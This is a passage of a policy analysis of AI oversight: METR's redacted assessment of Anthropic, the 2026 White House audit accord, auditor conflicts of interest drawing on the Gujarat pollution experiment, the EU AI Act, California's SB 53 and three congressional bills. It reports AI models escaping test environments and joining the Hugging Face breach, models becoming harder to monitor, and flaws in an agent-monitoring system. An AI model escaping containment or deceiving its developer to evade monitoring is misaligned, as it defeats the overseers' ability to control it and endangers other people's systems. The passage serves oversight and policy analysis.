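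Outsiders cannot check the determination because Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. Forecasts were also among the material it had removed from METR's assessment.

### What the assessment changed

METR's assessment clearly changed what the public knew. Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, and after reading it she thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Mowshowitz was less surprised because he had expected something similar, but he reported that many people had moved their forecasts earlier.

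It is much less clear that METR changed any decision at Anthropic. Before METR published anything, the company had warned investors in a filing that it might soon meet the threshold. But METR had finished its work by then, and Anthropic must have read the text to redact it, so METR may have influenced the filing. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, which is consistent with METR having influenced Anthropic or with Anthropic having reached its view independently. In any case, the company based its determination on expectations, while METR had mostly measured past progress.

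Anthropic had dropped its pause commitments in February, so meeting the threshold commits it to much less than a halt. Under its policy, the company plans to record critical AI development and to use AI to look for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders, meaning "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It also plans more security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and internal testing that finds more jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the November filing, it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

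An independent group with good access found a danger sign, and the developer publicly agreed within a week, but nobody outside Anthropic had the authority to decide what should happen next. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena the company for the full report, and Mowshowitz endorsed the idea. A subpoena could get the evidence to elected officials without revealing it to competitors, but it would not give the officials power over the research.

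### The accord of 29 September

The White House had already tried to spread outside assessment to more companies through a voluntary accord, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

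The accord focused on four voluntary steps. The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls" and to work with an "independent external auditor" who would assess whether those controls worked. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors. The companies also agreed to protections against unintended access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The Hugging Face breach two months earlier had made such access an obvious concern.

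Under the schedule that followed in December, the companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and adopt their internal standards by 31 January 2027. This order is odd because the auditors will start work up to a month before the standards they are supposed to audit are in place. A company could use the time to get its auditor's advice on the standards, but the auditor would then be judging its own advice. The auditor might also accept a weak standard and report truthfully that the company met it.

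Neither deadline requires a finished audit, and the schedule sets no date for the first report or for fixing what an auditor finds. A company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump planned a committee of about ten people to oversee the accord. Under the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

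Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both develop large models and both made the White House commitments of 2023. Microsoft also has a testing agreement with CAISI. The Chinese developers whose open-weight models CAISI has been testing did not sign either, which is unsurprising for an agreement with an American president. Nvidia signed, but it is mainly a chip maker.

The accord still improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because it calls for an outside opinion on a company's controls, and that opinion could cover a research prototype that will never be released. An auditor who had asked OpenAI in June 2026 how its test environments connected to the internet might have prevented a lot of trouble.

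### When the audited company chooses the auditor

Each signatory apparently chooses and pays its own auditor, since the reported terms don't assign that job to anyone else. An auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to avoid embarrassing the client. Even without lying, it can agree to a narrow scope, accept an explanation it would otherwise have checked, or describe a serious fault as an area for improvement.

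The choice of auditor can bias the results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose three firms would assess the same controls honestly, and only one would find them adequate. If the company can guess their views from earlier work, it will hire that firm, and the public will see a favourable report.

Financial auditing has had this problem for much longer. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made a committee of independent directors responsible for choosing a listed company's auditor, restricted the other services the auditor could sell to the company, and created a public body to inspect auditors. The accord borrows the idea of a board committee, but its reported terms include no equivalent of the inspections or the restrictions on other services.

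Refusing payment removes only part of the conflict of interest. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access to their models and free use of them, and it cannot do this kind of assessment without such access. It acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. One member of the team had also discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

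METR has criticised Anthropic repeatedly and in public, despite depending on it for access. But METR is a non-profit whose reputation depends on its independence, and the accord does not require companies to hire similar assessors. A commercial firm that earns most of its income from the six signatories would be under more pressure to withhold criticism.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much this conflict matters comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with Gujarat's environmental regulator. The state required many industrial plants to have a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid an auditor, who measured its pollution and sent the results to the regulator.

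The researchers randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements at some of the plants, also chosen at random. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit. Across pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

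The new system made such false reports about 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the plants that had polluted most.

### How far the result carries over

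The incentive is the same in both industries, and the Gujarat readings just below the limit may resemble Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2". But Gujarat's auditors were hiding violations, while Anthropic was presenting an uncertain number in the way that suited it best. Anthropic wrote that statement itself, gave METR the less flattering private version and let METR publish the discrepancy.

A bigger difference is that the Gujarat system could reward auditors for accuracy because researchers measured the gas in the chimneys again, which gave them something close to the true value to compare with the auditors' readings. No such measurement exists for the speed of AI research, where METR's own estimate ran from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, or for the probability that a model will help someone make a biological weapon.

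Internal controls are easier to recheck, which is encouraging because they are the main subject of the accord. A second team can find out whether a test environment has no route to the internet, whether monitoring covers every training run, and whether the person on call has the authority to stop one. In a three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI has since reported that it patched the ones affecting its production systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny, whereas in Gujarat someone would have gone back to check.

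Gujarat also had enough qualified audit firms to assign them at random. Only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier AI developer, and some of them depend on the same few companies for access. A lottery among three candidates would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient one, but all three might hope to work for that developer later.

The experiment is good evidence that auditors respond to how they are chosen, paid and checked, but weaker evidence that better audits alone would make an AI company safer. Plants had a strong reason to clean up, because the audit reports went to a regulator that could fine them or shut them down. More honest reports about AI developers might not have the same effect while nobody who receives them has that power. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without central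 payment and repeat measurements.

### What would make the audits useful

The clearest lesson from Gujarat is that companies should not choose their auditors or pay them directly. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign each one an assessor from an approved list and change the assignment every few years. Congress is considering a version of this with licensed private verifiers. Assessors and developers recruit from the same small group of specialists, so it would also help to require a waiting period before an auditor's staff could work for a company they had audited, though this would make auditors harder to recruit.

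A developer may be less candid with an auditor it did not choose. Anthropic probably shared so much with METR because it knew and trusted its people, and it might give an assigned stranger only what the contract required. An assigned auditor would therefore need a right to see internal models, logs and training records, and to interview staff without a manager present. The auditor should also be able to publish the fact that the company refused a request. METR needed records more than models for its work on AI research, but an auditor of test environments has to try to break out of them.

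Someone other than the company also has to set the scope of an audit before the work starts. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. There may have been a good reason, but a company that can do this could also drop any question it expects to answer badly. The accord has a similar weakness as long as each signatory writes the standards for its own audit.

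METR's publication terms are a reasonable start. An auditor should always be able to publish its main conclusions and mark the ones that depend on secret evidence. A third party, such as a government official with a security clearance, could decide what counts as secret and would also get the full text. This would protect information that might speed up other developers and let at least one reader outside the company challenge the auditor's interpretation.

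Finally, the report has to reach someone who can act on it. Under the accord, it goes to a committee of the company's own board, which can overrule the chief executive but also has to think about the share price and the competition. Anthropic's board could read an unredacted warning and reasonably decide that stopping alone would only help its rivals. A government body that received the same warning could consider all the developers together, but CAISI, the obvious recipient, has no authority to order a pause. Even a modest rule would improve on this. It could give the company 30 days to answer each serious finding in writing, require an immediate report to the government if a test was endangering other people's computers, and let the auditor return to check the repairs.

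## The EU AI Act and California's SB 53: legal duties without prior approval

The auditors that companies hire under the White House accord will report to the companies' own boards, which can ignore their findings. The EU AI Act goes further by letting a public authority fine a developer or make it withdraw a model. California's SB 53 is less strict than the EU law. It requires large developers to publish their own safety rules and lets the state's attorney general sue developers that break them. Neither law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

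### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, such as additions and multiplications. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just enough to be covered.

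A developer whose model exceeds the training compute threshold can still argue that it poses no systemic risk, according to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also revise the criteria as the technology changes. It may need to, because the threshold does not count the computing power that models use when they run.

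The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, could spread widely, and could seriously affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so it covers much more than catastrophes.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has imposed four duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Developers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attacks on its safeguards. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack. Testing is therefore compulsory in the EU, but the developer runs the tests and is the first to judge whether the results are good enough.

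### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, has three main powers, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as escalating steps. First, the office can demand documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself, and the developer must give it access. Finally, it can require the developer to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if the office's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

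The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to another law firm's summary, WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that would be €300 million. The Commission can fine a developer for failing in its safety duties or for refusing to provide information or access. UK AISI and CAISI cannot impose a comparable penalty on a company that refuses them access.

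These powers work better on a model that is already on sale than on one about to launch. Requesting information, testing a model and negotiating a remedy could easily take months, and by then the developer may have released a successor. A recall would also do little to stop people from using an open-weight model they had already downloaded.

The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail, WSGR reports. It may not have enough staff to do otherwise. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect. By comparison, UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, though it had no laws to enforce. The Act also lets the AI Office have independent experts test models on its behalf, in a passage quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

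### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify what makes an evaluation adequate or a risk acceptable. Most of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds every developer of a covered model. Developers must show the Commission that they comply, either by following the Code or in some other way.

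The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires each signatory to write a framework with measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer explains which safeguards each tier requires, leaves a safety margin, and proceeds with development or release only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These requirements are more demanding than the Seoul commitments, though the developer still decides where to set the tiers.

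Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process or they have made a reasonable effort to find qualified evaluators and failed. Only a few organisations can do this work, so the second exception could apply quite often. The AI Office held a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be, and published the results in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

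By the time a model goes on the market, the developer must send the AI Office a report on its tests and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and finish the report within 15 business days. The developer can release the model without the office's approval and without waiting for a reply.

The Code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Officials must keep what they receive confidential, and the Code requires companies to publish summaries only if needed to address systemic risk. The AI Office may therefore know much more about a model than the public does.

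The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that matters for catastrophic risk. The list does not include DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot, the Chinese companies whose models CAISI has assessed.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Under a purely voluntary scheme, Meta would have had no further duties after refusing. In the EU, it must still meet Article 55 of the AI Act for any covered model it puts on the market, without the easier route to compliance that the Code offers.

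### The first four months of enforcement

In 2026 the EU delayed parts of the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, but it did not delay the duties for models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists postponements only for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category based on how a system is used. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026.

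The Commission first used those powers in the last week of August, when it demanded information from some developers of the most advanced models about how they protected models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, announced the requests in an interview with Euractiv but did not name the developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also asked more than 30 AI companies about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

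In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about that summer's escapes from test environments. The companies had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. A panel of independent experts contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

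This is a clear advantage over advisory testing, because the Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading answer.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after its powers began, the office had not announced a fine, a restriction on a model, or the results of any test of its own. Critics had already faulted the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

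### Does the Act apply during testing?

Any case over the escapes could fail because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official agreed that the AI Office would not enforce the rules during testing, but argued that they become enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both arguments.

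Scannell's reading fits the research prototype that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI never planned to release it. It fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well, because OpenAI released that model on 9 July, before the intrusion ended on 13 July. If the release included the EU, the model was already on the market when copies of it took part in the breach, although those copies had reduced safeguards. Article 55 also requires developers to assess risks that "may stem from the development" of a covered model, which supports the Commission's case.

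OpenAI notified the EU of the breach under the Act, according to an earlier report that Euractiv links to. This doesn't show that OpenAI accepts the Commission's interpretation, since a company can report an incident as a precaution and still argue later that it had no duty to. If the Commission's interpretation is rejected, the EU will, much like the American schemes, have strong powers over released models and weak ones over prototypes.

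### SB 53: the developer writes the rules

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

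SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
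- evade the control of its developer or user.

The threshold of 50 people is far below the thousands or tens of thousands of deaths in other definitions of extreme risk. But if a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack does not seem to meet the second condition, because a human is overseeing the model. The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025).

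SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. The law sets no standard for any of these. In the committee's words, it requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company that uses no outside assessors could apparently comply by saying so.

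When it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outsiders were involved. A system card can serve this purpose. The company may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must describe and justify the cuts as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

Unlike most of the other American schemes, SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public does not see these summaries, and the office gets no access to the models.

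### Incidents, employees and penalties

Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But few incidents qualify. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

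In response to opposition to the bill, legislators narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm. This was a mistake if the purpose is early warning, because reports of harmless escapes would let the state warn other developers before a worse one happens. The Hugging Face breach injured no one, so SB 53 did not require a report on the basis of injury.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal officials or certain people within the company. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. These employees may be the state's best source of evidence on whether a company is following its framework, since officials have no routine way to check. Late amendments removed the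 protection for contractors, although outside partners were involved in some of the containment failures of 2026.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which legislators cut from $10 million. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, compared with up to 3% in the EU. A large developer would probably worry more about the lawsuit and the publicity than about the fine.

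New York legislators first passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to SB 53. Developers get 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of the 15 days under SB 53, and the maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeat violations. New York is also creating an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services. The act is due to take effect in January 2027, unless Congress overrides such state laws first.

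### What California can check

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to learn about AI risks without locking in the wrong rules. Under this approach, the government trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, then checks their claims. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step and recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

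So far, SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on checking what they say. It gives officials no right to test a model. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement. The attorney general can investigate a violation, but only after someone notices a reason to suspect one.

In the law's first year, the public evidence about the largest developers still consisted mostly of documents that the companies wrote about themselves. Some of these are detailed. Anthropic's system cards give the number of attempts, the scores and many of the failures. An outsider can use these to criticise the methods, but not to repeat the tests or discover what the company left out. For example, disclosures under SB 53 would not have shown how close Anthropic's private estimate of its research speed-up was to twofold, which readers learned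 only from METR.

California's first public summary of incident reports is due by January 2027. It will contain only anonymous, combined information, so it may show how many incidents developers reported but not whether any particular company reports honestly.

California will also have to compete with the companies for people to do the checking. One writer of the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI.

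### Do voluntary promises become enforceable?

Supporters of these laws argue that they turn voluntary promises into enforceable ones. SB 53 does this for clear promises in a published framework. Suppose a company writes that it will not release a model above a certain biological threshold until an outside assessor has tested its safeguards. If the company releases such a model without the test, the attorney general has a fairly simple case. Before 2026, the company would mainly have had to worry about bad press.

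But a competitor that promises only to "apply appropriate safeguards, taking outside views into account where relevant" could release the same model with no outside test, and the attorney general would have to argue about what "appropriate" means. The first company has taken on more legal risk by being more specific, even if it is also more careful. SB 53 therefore gives company lawyers a reason to remove numbers and firm commitments from a framework.

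It is hard to tell whether this has happened. Anthropic dropped its pause commitments less than two months after SB 53 took effect, which fits the objection. But its stated reason was competition, and there is no public evidence that SB 53 influenced the decision.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. A company that does this can promise more in its voluntary policy than in the framework the state can enforce. SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to both documents, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

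A developer can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could apparently loosen a rule, release a model under the looser version and explain the change a few weeks later. But it can no longer abandon a rule quietly, which is an improvement on the 2023 commitments.

The EU is less vulnerable to vague promises because Article 55 applies whatever a developer writes in its framework. A framework without measurable tiers would not meet the Code, and the AI Office could treat it as a sign that the developer had not assessed its risks properly. If a developer offers during talks with the Commission to reduce a risk, Article 93 also lets the Commission make that offer legally binding, so the developer cannot drop it when a competitor catches up.

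Officials can use these advantages only if they can judge whether a tier is sensible and whether the tests behind it were any good. An open letter from The Future Society and other groups, whose supporters include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, points out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Uuk reports that the signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about their test results and use of computing power. Without that capacity, the AI Office can detect a missing report much more easily than an incorrect one.

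California could discourage vague frameworks by requiring each one to state a measurable threshold for every catastrophic risk, what the company will do when a model reaches it, and who outside the company will check. Legislators would lose some of the flexibility they wanted, and the state would need to update the requirements as testing improved. But careful companies would no longer take on extra legal risk by being specific. Raising the $1 million penalty without these requirements could make the problem worse, because it would increase the penalty for breaking a precise promise and leave vague promises almost as safe as before.

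## The FRONTIER, SAFE and MONITOR bills: testing with a power to block release

California can sue a developer that breaks its own safety rules, but it can't stop the release of a dangerous model. By early December 2026, members of Congress had written three bills that would let the federal government block such a release. They are the revised FRONTIER Act of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat; the SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy; and the MONITOR Act of Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat.

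*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bills as similar in structure. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a testing regime for advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. The bills differ mainly in who does the testing and whether a model needs approval before release.

| | FRONTIER, July 2026 | FRONTIER, revised | SAFE draft | MONITOR |
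|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Trahan (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Schiff (D) |
| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies | Private verifiers |
| Release | Allowed unless the commerce secretary issues an emergency order | Allowed unless the government blocks it | Model must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block it | Needs approval first |
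| State laws | Overrides them on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Leaves stronger ones in place | Leaves stronger ones in place | Leaves stronger ones in place |

### How FRONTIER changed

FRONTIER grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought the override would make it do more harm than good.

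Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, with four co-sponsors from both parties. Its override of state law was narrower. States could still have regulated how people use AI, but could not have imposed new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law as examples of the laws the override targeted.

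The revised bill would not override stronger state laws, which removes the main objection to the earlier versions. That change may also have lost the bill its Republican support. Trahan has said she is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally signed on to the new version.

### Which developers the July text covered

The July text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. It used most of that law's definition of a catastrophic risk but added some cases the law leaves out. Helping someone build a cyber weapon would have counted even if a human directed the attack. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a loss of control over a model, even if no one was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the escapes that led to the Hugging Face breach.

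A company's other duties depended on its size, measured over three years. A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development would have had to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. Only a company with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion would have needed a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough.

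These limits protect small companies, but a startup that had spent $15 billion of its investors' money and earned $2 billion would not need a verifier either, however dangerous its model. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power.

### When is a model safe enough?

The verifier would have to decide whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The July text defines this as enough protection for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. If B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause, a natural reading is that a model passes when

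B > p × L

If a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, the model would pass with any probability of catastrophe below 5%. Few people would call a 4% chance of a catastrophe acceptable, especially as the company and its customers would get most of the benefit while other people could suffer most of the harm. The result also depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If one verifier estimates it at 1% and another at 10%, they will reach opposite conclusions from the same tests.

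Under SAFE, the government instead sets safety standards that models must meet. Hashim and colleagues describe FRONTIER as the least prescriptive of the three bills because it has no binding federal safety standards. SAFE is closer to what the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations requested in a September letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding standards set by the government rather than the companies, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. But officials writing standards for SAFE would face the same uncertainty about probabilities. They could avoid some of it by requiring things that are easier to check, such as a test environment with no route to the internet.

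### Private verifiers or government evaluators

FRONTIER and MONITOR both rely on private verifiers. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes this approach. He argues that fixed rules can't keep up with AI, and in a statement published by Capitol Releases he called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

Verifiers would have very few customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. If they all paid similar fees, a verifier that served all of them could lose about a fifth of its income by upsetting one. Verifiers might then compete by being lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat seem to have done.

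The July text has some protections against this. A verifier would have to show it was independent of the AI industry, get its methods approved and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't remove the awkward parts first, as Anthropic could with METR's published assessment. Officials could also order another assessment to check a verifier's findings, much as the researchers in Gujarat had technicians remeasure the pollution. But the developer would still choose its verifier.

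A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. But it would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, because a victim would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Some immunity may be necessary, since few organisations would take on work that could bankrupt them after one honest mistake. But the immunity makes the loss of a licence the main way of holding verifiers accountable for outcomes, and officials may hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three verifiers exist.

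SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies, which would avoid the problem of companies paying their own evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, because there are so few developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry. Evaluators working on site could also notice scattered warnings like those that OpenAI's teams failed to connect before the Hugging Face breach.

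They would have conflicts of their own, since an evaluator who works with a company's researchers every day may come to share their assumptions or want a job there. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, limits how long each can stay at the same site. An AI regulator could do the same, but it would need enough specialists to rotate. CAISI's 2026 budget would not pay for a strong team at each of five companies.

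### Approval first, or release unless blocked

A company that hears nothing from the regulator can release its model under FRONTIER but not under MONITOR. This difference matters most when the evidence is unclear or the regulator is short of staff, and both will probably happen often.

The July version of FRONTIER would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could apply to only some users or uses. It would also cover models trained largely on the blocked model's outputs, so a developer couldn't escape it by training a close copy. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

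Because an order requires "imminent" danger, many of a verifier's criticisms could not lead to one. If a verifier finds a company's safeguards inadequate but sees no immediate danger, the company must explain in writing what it will do, and the verifier gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The July text sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to report, but none for rejecting the verifier's advice. Regulations could make some corrections compulsory. Without them, much of this system would still be advisory testing, though verifiers would have better access and someone in government would be guaranteed to read their findings.

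Requiring approval closes that gap only if someone can do the testing. In its comments on a proposed framework for frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology observed that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It would have little force until the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

Suppose developers submit 24 models a year and the evaluators can test 18 properly. If a model may be released once a deadline passes, six untested models reach the public every year. If models have to wait instead, the queue grows by six a year, and the evaluators will be under pressure to shorten their tests. They could approve all 24 on time but miss dangers that longer tests would have found. A bill that creates a power to block release should therefore also provide a testing budget that grows with the number of models, perhaps funded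 by developer fees.

### Testing before a company's own staff use a model

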